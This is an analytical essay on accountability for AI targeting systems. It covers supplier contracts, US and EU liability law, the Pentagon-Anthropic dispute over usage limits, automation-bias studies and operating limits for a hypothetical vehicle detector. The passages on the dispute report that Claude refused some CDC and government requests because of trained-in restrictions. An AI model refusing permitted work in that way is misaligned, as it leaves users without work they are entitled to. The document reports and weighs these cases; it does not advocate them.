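The simplest failure is that nobody is responsible for a decision. Tractors can be missing from the training footage without anyone deciding to leave them out, because the company uses the video it has, the contractor assumes the company has checked it, and the ministry assumes the contractor has. JSP 936 requires a named person for the training data, who would have to check it. Committees can cause the same problem. Three officials must approve an American autonomous weapon, but the directive does not single out one of them to answer for the approval afterwards, so each could reasonably believe that another had read the test report closely.

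Many transfers are easy to miss. If the contractor lowers the score at which the detector draws boxes, the unit has in effect received a different detector, and the test team's signature no longer covers it. The same happens when one unit lends the software to another that works in a desert. The UK Ministry of Defence expects more AI systems to pass from research and purchasing teams to operational commands, and some of its organisations are setting up groups to coordinate these transfers.

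Reorganisation adds to the difficulty. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for the Pentagon's unmanned systems. He proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials were still setting it up. If such a body takes over a weapon, its head needs to know which limits came with the original approval. A record that still names the previous owner may be worse than no record, because people will assume that someone is still monitoring the weapon.

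The person named in the record may also lack the power to act. JSP 936 requires staff to take a system out of use if it behaves unacceptably, but a capability manager who needs a general's permission to do so can only send a warning. Before anyone signs, the ministry should ask each owner what they could stop and how quickly. If an owner could stop nothing, the ministry should name someone more senior.

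Lack of knowledge is harder to spot, since an officer can sign a test report without understanding it. An officer who approved the detector for its 98% accuracy, unaware that about two boxes in three are wrong, would be formally accountable for a risk they did not understand. The skills shortage described in the British statements suggests that this could be common. One simple check is for each owner to write the residual risk in their own words and for the testers to correct it before the owner signs.

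## Dividing responsibility between the state and its suppliers

The officials named in the accountability record can answer only for what they could find out, and the company holds much of that information. Its staff know which footage they threw away, how often they disagreed about a label, which earlier versions of the system did badly at dusk, and what changed between versions. The ministry's inspector learned that the training footage had no tractors only because the contract allowed inspections. A ministry that asks for the right to inspect only after it has paid may not get it.

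The company, in turn, may know little about how the army uses its product. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, describes an extreme case. Once Anthropic has supplied its language model, Claude, for the Pentagon's systems, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what users type. A monitoring program rates how risky users' requests are, but Anthropic cannot see the ratings.

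### Contract terms

Some contract terms move knowledge to the people who need it, and others decide who pays if something goes wrong. For the vehicle detector, the main ones might look like this:

| Term | What the contract could require | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A description of the training footage, all test results and a list of known failures | Reveal failures that nobody looked for |
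| Access for testers | A copy of the model, with its weights, that the ministry can run as often as it likes | Explain a single box |
| Notice of updates | A month's warning, a list of changes and the right to keep the old version | Show what the changes do, which takes new trials |
| Warranty | A promise that the detector finds 90% of military vehicles on farmland in daylight | Cover snow, dusk or deserts |
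| Incident reporting | The company passes on faults that other customers find, and the army passes on wrong boxes | Get round secrecy, unless company staff have clearances |
| Indemnity | One side pays the claims that injured people bring against the other | Prevent the injury |

Warranties need particular care when the model is opaque. The company can promise an error rate, which the ministry can test, but it cannot sensibly promise that the detector will never mark a tractor. It can also promise that it has disclosed every failure its staff know about. After an accident, investigators can check that promise against the company's emails and test logs without understanding the model.

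An update to an AI system may replace the whole model. Anthropic, for example, cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model instead. The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before approving it, by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. This arrangement is sound because the buyer does not depend on the seller's own evaluation, but the testers will still miss problems if Anthropic does not tell them where its models tend to fail.

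The contract should also name the exact version of the model. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not one tailored for government.

### General-purpose models and long chains

The company built the vehicle detector to find vehicles, so the ministry can hold the company to a standard for finding them. A general-purpose model such as Claude has no single task, and its maker may have no test results for the task a ministry has in mind.

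Makers partly deal with this through usage policies, which list things customers agree not to do. Anthropic's policy covers applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". The version for the Pentagon's suppliers was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

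A company that supplies a model cannot honestly warrant it for a task the company has never tested. The contractor that builds the model into targeting software can test the finished product, so it is better placed to warrant its performance. The model company can warrant what only it knows, such as which version it delivered and what failures it has seen. A contractor that cannot inspect the model may refuse to warrant the product's performance, or charge heavily for the risk, and the ministry then has to pay that price or carry the risk itself.

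Each extra supplier is another place where a warning can get lost. Suppose the model company tells the contractor that a new version does worse on half-hidden trucks, and the contractor decides this is too minor to pass on to the ministry. Lawyers try to prevent this with flow-down clauses, which require a contractor to include the ministry's terms in its subcontracts. A model company with millions of civilian customers may not accept those terms to win one small army's order.

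Warnings can also change meaning as people pass them on. One grievance in the Anthropic dispute was that a company executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to another military software supplier. According to the court for the Northern District of California, the government's record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task or thought the task was wrong. A ministry would want to respond very differently to those two concerns.

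### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage limits were in force throughout, and the Pentagon had not treated them as a security risk.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage limits and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract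 for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he refused partly because Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. The company knew this from studying the model's failures. He also objected on principle, because AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, and because the company believed that giving up the limits would betray its founding purpose. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

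The Pentagon's main objection was that a company should not decide how the military fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a usage limit. If that account is right, the Pentagon had good reason to worry, because a commander under fire cannot wait for a supplier's approval. Michael also cited the executive's comment about the operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. The federal court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage limits.

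On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would let the Pentagon exclude it as a supplier, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Federal Government and Anthropic* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and the next morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

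On the night of 27 February, Sam Altman of OpenAI announced a deal to put the company's models on the Pentagon's classified network. He said the deal prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. A Reason article the next day called such terms identical to those for which the Pentagon had punished Anthropic. The terms may differ, though, because a person can be responsible for a strike without having chosen the target.

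Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon was relying on two laws. One covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, while the other refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person". In April, the appeals court hearing the case under the broader law refused to suspend the exclusion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed financial harm to one company against judicial management of military AI supply during a war.

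Anthropic won in California on 27 August under the narrower law. By then the government had retreated from its claim that the company had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Rita Lin concluded that the Pentagon was punishing a critic. She held that the wider measures were unlawful but left the Pentagon free to buy from another supplier.

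On 25 September the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority found ample support for the exclusion. It reasoned that Anthropic admits training restrictions into Claude, that these restrictions had stopped tasks for government users more than once, and that the argument about the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform. On the retaliation claim, the majority answered that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term, according to the passages in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest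 and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for taking key meanings from a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision on the request by late November. The exclusion under the broader law therefore stands for now, and the California ruling was still in effect when the appeals panel ruled.

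Opacity helped the Pentagon's case. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. If nobody can read a model's weights and confirm that it will do as asked, the buyer has to rely partly on trust in its maker. But this is true of every rival language model, so it is a better argument for testing all of them than for excluding one. The Pentagon's stronger and more specific argument is that a model that has learned to refuse some tasks may unexpectedly refuse a similar one, and testers may not find that case before a military unit encounters it.

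Opinion outside the courts follows similar lines. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer, who had filed a brief for the Pentagon, thinks the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply chain risk.

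### NSPM-11 and "any lawful use"

While the cases were under way, the White House extended the Pentagon's position to all national security agencies through NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that also ordered a revision of the autonomous weapons directive. Agencies must make sure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of acting against the memorandum's policies, even if those companies are only subcontractors. An agency can end a contract for default, which treats the supplier as at fault, or for convenience, which does not. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report each exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

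The memorandum does not mention usage policies, but Breaking Defense interprets it as aimed at companies that restrict government use, with exceptions that would let the National Security Agency keep using Anthropic's Mythos model. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). The rule against unannounced changes is good regardless of the merits of the Anthropic dispute, because each version of a system needs its own trials.

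"Any lawful use" terms are harder to judge because a usage limit both lets the supplier forbid a use and warns the buyer that the product may not be fit for it. There is a good case for removing the supplier's power to forbid uses, since ministers and commanders, unlike company directors, answer to the public for the use of force. But deleting the limit also removes the warning, unless the supplier provides one separately.

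A lawful use can still go badly. No treaty prohibits an army from flying the detector over snow, where it may be nearly useless. A contract could permit any lawful use but also list the conditions the company has tested, the uses it advises against, and why. An official who approved a use against that advice would have to sign for it in the accountability record.

Under a contract term allowing any lawful use, the supplier would no longer answer for how the army chose to use the product, but would still answer for how it built the product and for what it hid. The term could even increase the supplier's liability, because courts in product cases often ask whether the maker should have foreseen how people would use the product. A supplier that had agreed to any lawful use could hardly argue that autonomous targeting was unforeseeable.

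### Suing a supplier in the United States

Suppose the detector contributes to a strike that injures the tractor's driver or an allied soldier. American law makes it difficult to sue the government over either injury. Since *Feres v. United States* (1950), American soldiers have been unable to sue the government for injuries connected with their service, and the statute that allows negligence claims against it excludes claims that arise abroad. Injured people therefore often sue the manufacturer instead.

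The leading case concerns a Marine helicopter that crashed into the sea off Virginia in 1983. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, and a jury awarded $725,000. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if it can show three things:

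1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that the government had chosen the design, and that a jury should not overrule a military trade-off between safety and performance. It also expected suppliers to pass the cost of claims back to the state through higher prices. Justice Brennan, dissenting, objected that Congress had declined to enact such an immunity.

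Courts have not settled how this applies to a trained network. The ministry might require the detector to find 90% of military vehicles, but nobody specifies the weights. A judge could decide that the government knowingly accepted a 10% failure rate, or that it never considered the feature that caused the harm. For products bought off the shelf, the Court's own example supports the second conclusion. If an official orders standard helicopters by model number, the Court said, the government has no significant interest in which way the hatch opens. A general-purpose language model sold to the government in the same form as to any other customer seems much closer to that standard helicopter than to one built to order.

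If the specification allowed some errors, a single wrong box would not show that the detector had failed to conform. The duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a company that never tests its detector on tractors has nothing to disclose about them. A ministry can use the contract to require the company to test for certain failures and report what it finds.

A supplier may have a broader defence if the injury happens in combat. The government is immune from claims that arise from the "combatant activities" of its forces in wartime, and some courts have extended this immunity to contractors. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Families sued the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court dismissed both claims, reasoning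 that in wartime nobody owes a duty of care to people the military targets, even by mistake. The tractor driver's claim would probably fail in that court for the same reason. Anyone relying on the older rulings also has to consider *Hencely v. Fluor*, a case the Supreme Court took up in 2025 about a contractor accused of breaking its contract and military orders.

Secrecy can end a case before a court considers any of this. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship's automatic Phalanx gun did not stop the missiles, and families sued its makers. In *Bareford v. General Dynamics* (1992), an appeals court dismissed the case because a trial would have risked exposing state secrets. A case about the vehicle detector could end the same way, because it would need evidence of when the detector fails.

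### The European rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 is far more helpful to people injured by opaque products. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can then try to prove otherwise. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply the directive, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date.

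The directive has no general exemption for defence products, so it appears to cover a contractor that sells the detector to a European ministry. In practice, its use is much more limited. A driver injured outside the EU would first have to show that a member state's law governs the claim. The driver could claim for injuries but not for a tractor used only for work, and the army could not claim for a lost drone. The manufacturer can also avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence should not succeed merely because nobody can explain the network, since a trial with 500 tractors would have revealed the fault. It is less clear how a court would treat a company that withheld evidence because it was classified.

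The EU's AI Act is of little further help because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the Product Liability Directive, a claimant can also establish a presumption of defect by showing that a product broke mandatory safety rules, but the AI Act sets no such rules for a purely military detector. If the company sold the same model to a civilian border agency, the Act could apply to that use.

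### Strict liability or state indemnity

Strict liability would make the supplier pay for harm from a defect even if nobody had been careless. Under a state indemnity, the government instead promises to pay claims against the supplier. In the United States, Public Law 85-804 lets the Pentagon make such promises for unusually hazardous work.

Whether strict liability or a full indemnity is better depends largely on who could have prevented the harm. Suppose that adding tractors to the training footage would cost the company £200,000 and prevent £1 million of expected harm. A strictly liable company will add them, while one with a full indemnity has no financial reason to. Now suppose that the army flies the detector at dusk, outside the tested conditions. The company cannot stop this, so making it pay would only lead it to charge more or stop selling to the army, and would give commanders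 less reason to wait for daylight.

The Supreme Court was right in *Boyle* that the state tends to pay in the end, but how it pays matters. If suppliers bear the cost of defects, a careful one can offer a lower price than a careless one, and an indemnity removes that advantage. However, strict liability could bankrupt a small company after one bad strike, leaving the victims with nothing, and insurers will struggle to price the risk if accident records are secret.

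The state should probably compensate injured people first, without making them prove which supplier was at fault, and then recover the money from any supplier that broke a promise within its control. Such breaches would include hiding a known failure, changing the model without notice and falsifying test results, and no indemnity should cover them. The state would bear the cost of errors it accepted when it approved the system, such as wrongly marked objects within the agreed error rate. Enforcement is the weak point, because a ministry may hesitate to pursue a company whose software its troops use every day.

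## Setting limits for commanders and operators

The number of wrong strikes depends largely on how the unit uses the system, regardless of how the state and its suppliers divide the cost of those strikes. A commander cannot find out why the detector drew a box round a tractor, but can decide where the drones fly, what the unit does with each box and when it must stop using the system. An explanation might help the commander pick out the wrong boxes, but limits on use restrict the damage from any wrong box, even if nobody has found its cause.

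Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that commanders exercise much of their control before an attack, through the rules and parameters they set, because nobody can interrupt every step a fast system takes. This control works only if commanders know enough to set sensible rules. Wood and Rebera think a commander should not use a system without at least some idea of what mistakes it might make and how serious they would be.

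### What each limit contains

| Limit | Error it contains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets, such as vehicles but never people | The system marks something that nobody tested it on | The unit has to find other targets by slower means |
| Area | The terrain differs from the trials, or many civilians live there | Enemy forces outside the area are safe from the system, and may work out where the boundary is |
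| Duration | The scene changes after the commander approves the attack | A weapon may run out of time before it finds its target |
| Number of engagements | The same fault causes one wrong strike after another | An attack on a large force takes longer |
| Independent confirmation | A single wrong output leads to a strike | Each target takes extra minutes and a second crew or sensor, and moving targets may escape |
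| Power to abort | Somebody notices a mistake after launch | The weapon needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam or trace |

A limit on the number of engagements can reduce the harm from faults that nobody has noticed. Suppose one in ten strikes by an autonomous weapon would hit the wrong target. If the unit has to stop and review the results after five strikes, it will have hit an average of 0.5 wrong targets by then, with a 41% chance of having hit at least one. In 50 strikes without a pause, it would hit about five. The limit does not make any single strike safer, and it helps only if someone examines the results before the next five strikes.

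Confirmation protects civilians only if the second source could have contradicted the first. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The intercepts were evidence that the enemy was near, but not that the movement was the enemy. The same warnings had probably also primed the snipers and gunners to expect an attack.

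Software can produce the same false reassurance. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs and technical specifications. Participants followed the advice more often when they could see that the photographs and specifications pointed to the same conclusion, even though the researchers had set the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed. An army that runs the same detector on video from two drones could easily place too much trust in matching results, since a detector that misidentifies a tractor from one angle may also misidentify it from another.

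### What a person needs to be in control

Most of these limits depend on somebody carrying them out. To control how a unit uses the detector, an operator needs four things:

- **Information:** evidence about the vehicle besides the box and its score, such as live video or a report from another crew.
- **Time:** long enough to examine that evidence.
- **Competence:** skill in recognising vehicles, and knowledge of where the detector tends to fail.
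- **Authority to refuse:** the power to reject a box without anyone's permission and without being punished for it.

An operator whose job is to approve a system's outputs may have a "reject" button but little reason or opportunity to press it. For example, someone who joined the targeting team last week may not know enough to recognise a mistake. The screen may show only a still picture with a box and a score, with the next one due in eight seconds. The operator may also hesitate to reject an output if the commander keeps a tally of who slows the team down.

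Pilots could face the same difficulty. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers a fighter pilot who supervises AI-enabled drones while flying. If a drone quickly supplied a list of targets, the pilot might not notice that the AI had wrongly tagged a civilian aircraft as a threat.

Taking away a person's choices can also weaken their sense of responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched a simulated delivery drone get into ten critical situations. They had up to seven seconds to choose an action in each, and the support software left six, four, two or only one of the actions available. People with one action chose faster and more accurately than the others, but felt less responsible when the drone crashed at the end. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. People with one action could reject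 it, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. The software's advice was good until the last round, so they seldom had reason to refuse. Still, an interface that offers "approve" or "do nothing" may not feel like a choice to the person using it.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Even an operator with the time and authority to overrule a machine may defer to it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong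 at random.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Moderate knowledge and experience seem to have made people more willing to rely on the AI. However, switching is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these rates do not show how much harm that reliance would do.

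*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports results from the same test for 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took it in May 2025. It compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because they count the many trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gave cadets an 8.3% chance of following it and the public an 18.2% chance.

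Military training may explain the difference, but the study cannot establish that. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and one of the researchers works at West Point. The cadets also rejected good advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%. Rejecting good advice can kill people too. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the *Vincennes* had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian before the crew shot it down. The test also could not show whether people overlook things the AI fails to mark, such as trucks under netting.

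People deferred far more in a simulated drone campaign with 135 participants, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify it from memory. A humanoid robot gave a random opinion, and participants decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, little better than chance.

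The studies' results most likely differ because people in the aircraft test could check the answer themselves, while those in the drone simulation had only a fading memory to rely on. This is a guess, since the tasks and participants differed in other ways, but it supports giving operators live video to examine instead of a single frame.

Operators also get tired. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 active-duty personnel trained to find threats on the seabed. The participants searched sonar images four times while staying awake for more than 24 hours, once without automatic cues, while fresh, and three times with cues. With the cues, their accuracy held steady as they tired, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Nobody searched without cues while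 tired, so the study cannot show whether the cues kept accuracy from falling.

Frequent false alarms can cancel out the benefit of an aid. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports laboratory experiments in which early warning sounds helped people spot road hazards about 0.4 seconds sooner, even when only 80% of the warnings were reliable. Once the errors included false alarms, the warnings no longer helped. The vehicle detector produces about two wrong boxes for every right one, so the army should check that operators find more vehicles with the detector than without it.

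### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Telling operators more about a system can make their decisions worse. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024) describes a simulated cancer screening in which 645 people without medical training looked for tumours in breast scans, most of them with help from software that drew red boxes. Only 6% of the scans contained a tumour. The software found 33%, 67% or 83% of the tumours, depending on the version, and some participants were told which figure applied. They raised more false alarms than participants who were not told when using the two weaker versions, but not when using the best one.

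They were told the software's recall, which is the share of tumours it finds. By the trial counts, only 7% of its boxes were right in the weakest version and 17% in the best. Someone told that a system finds 83% of tumours may easily assume that a box is probably right. An army that told operators only that the detector finds 95% of military vehicles would invite the same misunderstanding. The army should also tell them that two boxes in three are wrong, although Kunar and colleagues did not test whether such a warning works.

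Explanations of individual outputs have a mixed record. Mishra and colleagues gave some participants written reasons for the car prices. These participants accepted correct advice more often than those without explanations (74.6% of cases compared with 69.9%), but they overrode wrong advice less often (37.7% compared with 40.0%). The review *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Advice with explanations from a biased model lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them notice the bias.

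Explanations may work better if they point to something the reader can check. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which explanations picked out the relevant parts of the evidence and described how they affected the verdict. People who read these explanations did not follow wrong advice more often than people who had no explanation. This is a modest success, because it does not show that the explanations helped people catch errors. The detector could similarly enlarge the part of the video that affected the score and let the operator decide whether the "gun barrel" is a load of pipes.

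None of the explanation studies involved soldiers choosing targets. Together, the studies give a commander little reason to relax a limit just because a system provides explanations.

### The moral crumple zone

If operators tend to miss errors, people may blame them when an error gets through. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human similarly absorbs the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

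Filler describes the same shift of blame from the side of senior leaders and calls it "moral car washing". Leaders can plead that they lacked knowledge, control or evidence, which pushes accountability down to operators who could not have intervened.

A person who takes the blame for a mistake they didn't directly make is not in a crumple zone if they had power over the conditions that led to it. In Filler's example, a ship's captain loses command after a negligent collision that happened while the captain was asleep. The captain had authority over how the crew trained and kept watch. An operator who inherited a model, a score threshold and an eight-second deadline had no comparable power.

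The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 fit Elish's idea only partly. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the three deaths to a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated decision aid started it, and an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings made it worse. The first missile hit a British Tornado that the Patriot system had classified as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew had some authority to refuse, but a British inquiry in 2004 found that they had about a minute to decide and that their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. They also lacked equipment that would have shown them more of the airspace. The inquiry did not leave the blame with them, but listed the system's classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the firing doctrine among the contributing factors.

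Israel's Lavender system is harder to judge because people dispute how the army used it. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that about 10% of its marks were known to be wrong. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male.

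The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, also think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

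If the officers are right, an analyst with 20 seconds could hardly have verified whether a man belonged to an armed group. The most important decision, on Kahn and colleagues' account, was the commanders' choice of how much uncertainty to accept. Either way, blaming only the analyst would overlook the people who set the conditions. But neither account shows that analysts were blamed, so Lavender is better evidence that a crumple zone could form than that one did.

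### Treating users as handlers

Wood proposes giving operators more control by treating them as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. An army cannot buy a trained dog and expect it to obey a stranger, and Wood thinks the same is true of AI. Future handlers would join while the developer was still training the system. They would study the data and try to trick or break the system to learn first-hand when it fails. In the field, they could halt a strike they judged too dangerous. Afterwards, they would help investigate faults and have a say in retraining.

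Two operators of the vehicle detector might spend a month with the company, trying the detector on tractors, netting and half-hidden trucks. They would gain competence that a one-hour course cannot give, and the standing to tell a commander that the detector was unsuitable for a mission.

Exhaustion can impair the judgement even of people who know the system well. Wood and Rebera describe practical judgement as the ability to see what matters in a situation when no rule covers it, and they think fatigue and stress deplete it. They therefore think commanders should avoid opaque systems by default. In their example, a commander can handle the enemy forces now gathering but expects a second front to overwhelm her, and no subordinate or simpler system can take over enough of the work. She might let an opaque system sort surveillance data or shoot down incoming missiles, within limits, to save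 her judgement for decisions that need it more.

This is a sensible way to decide what to delegate, but it relies on commanders knowing how well they can still judge. In the sonar study, fatigue made people worse at telling when they were wrong, which is much the same ability. A fixed limit on hours awake would be cruder but safer than asking officers to assess how tired they are. Wood and Rebera accept that institutional rules can act as a check on a commander's intuition.

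Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs fails in several ways. Unlike a dog, a networked system can repeat its mistake across many weapons. Handlers also have to look for different warning signs, because an AI system may fail due to bad training data or enemy interference, whereas a dog may misbehave because it is frightened. Handlers may also grow too fond of the machine, and Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

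The comparison is also weak on blame. Wood holds that handlers are responsible for what their AI does, as dog handlers are for their dogs. But a frightened dog usually shows it, whereas the detector can draw the same box with the same score whether it is right or wrong. If handlers also had to answer for the company's training footage and the error rate that officials accepted, they would become a crumple zone, taking the blame for other people's decisions. It would be fairer to hold them responsible for using the detector outside its limits or ignoring warning signs they had learned to recognise.

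### Limits for the vehicle detector

In the area where 32% of its boxes are right, the unit's orders for the detector might look like this:

| Limit | Order to the unit |
|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Use boxes to decide where to look for military vehicles. Nobody may order a strike on the strength of a box or a score |
| Area | Only farmland like that in the trials, outside a marked zone round each hospital |
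| Duration | Only in daylight from April to October. Permission lapses after eight hours, or at once if the company changes the model |
| Number of engagements | After three strikes that began with a box, stop and review the results |
| Independent confirmation | A second person examines fresh footage or another source without seeing the box, the score or the first operator's opinion |
| Power to abort | The operator, the second checker and the drone crew can each stop a strike without asking permission |

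These orders take a lot of work to follow. Suppose the drones film 10,000 objects in an eight-hour day, which produces 293 boxes, or one every 98 seconds. If an operator spends 30 seconds on each, the first look takes about two and a half hours. If that look removes 90% of the 198 wrong boxes and none of the 95 right ones, 115 remain for the second checker, who needs about another nine and a half hours at five minutes per box.

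The total is about 12 hours of checking, or nearly eight minutes for each real vehicle. The unit would need at least two people checking for most of the day, and probably a third for breaks and busy periods. If the second checker also catches 90% of the wrong boxes, about two will reach the commander.

Rushing the first look would create more work than it saves. If operators spend only 10 seconds on each box and catch half the wrong ones, they save about an hour and a half. But they pass on 79 more wrong boxes, which take the second checker more than six and a half hours. If that person also hurries and catches only half, about 50 wrong boxes will reach the commander instead of two.

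When the queue grows too long, the unit should fly fewer drones or raise the score threshold. The stricter setting would cut checking time from 12 hours to about eight, but it would find 80 of the 100 military vehicles instead of 95. These timings are invented, so the unit should measure its own during an exercise, adding known false boxes and recording how many of them people catch.

Careful checking will let some real targets escape, since a truck travelling at 50 km/h covers about four kilometres during a five-minute check. When issuing the orders, the commander should say that this loss is acceptable. Otherwise, operators who see trucks getting away will feel pressure to shorten the checks.

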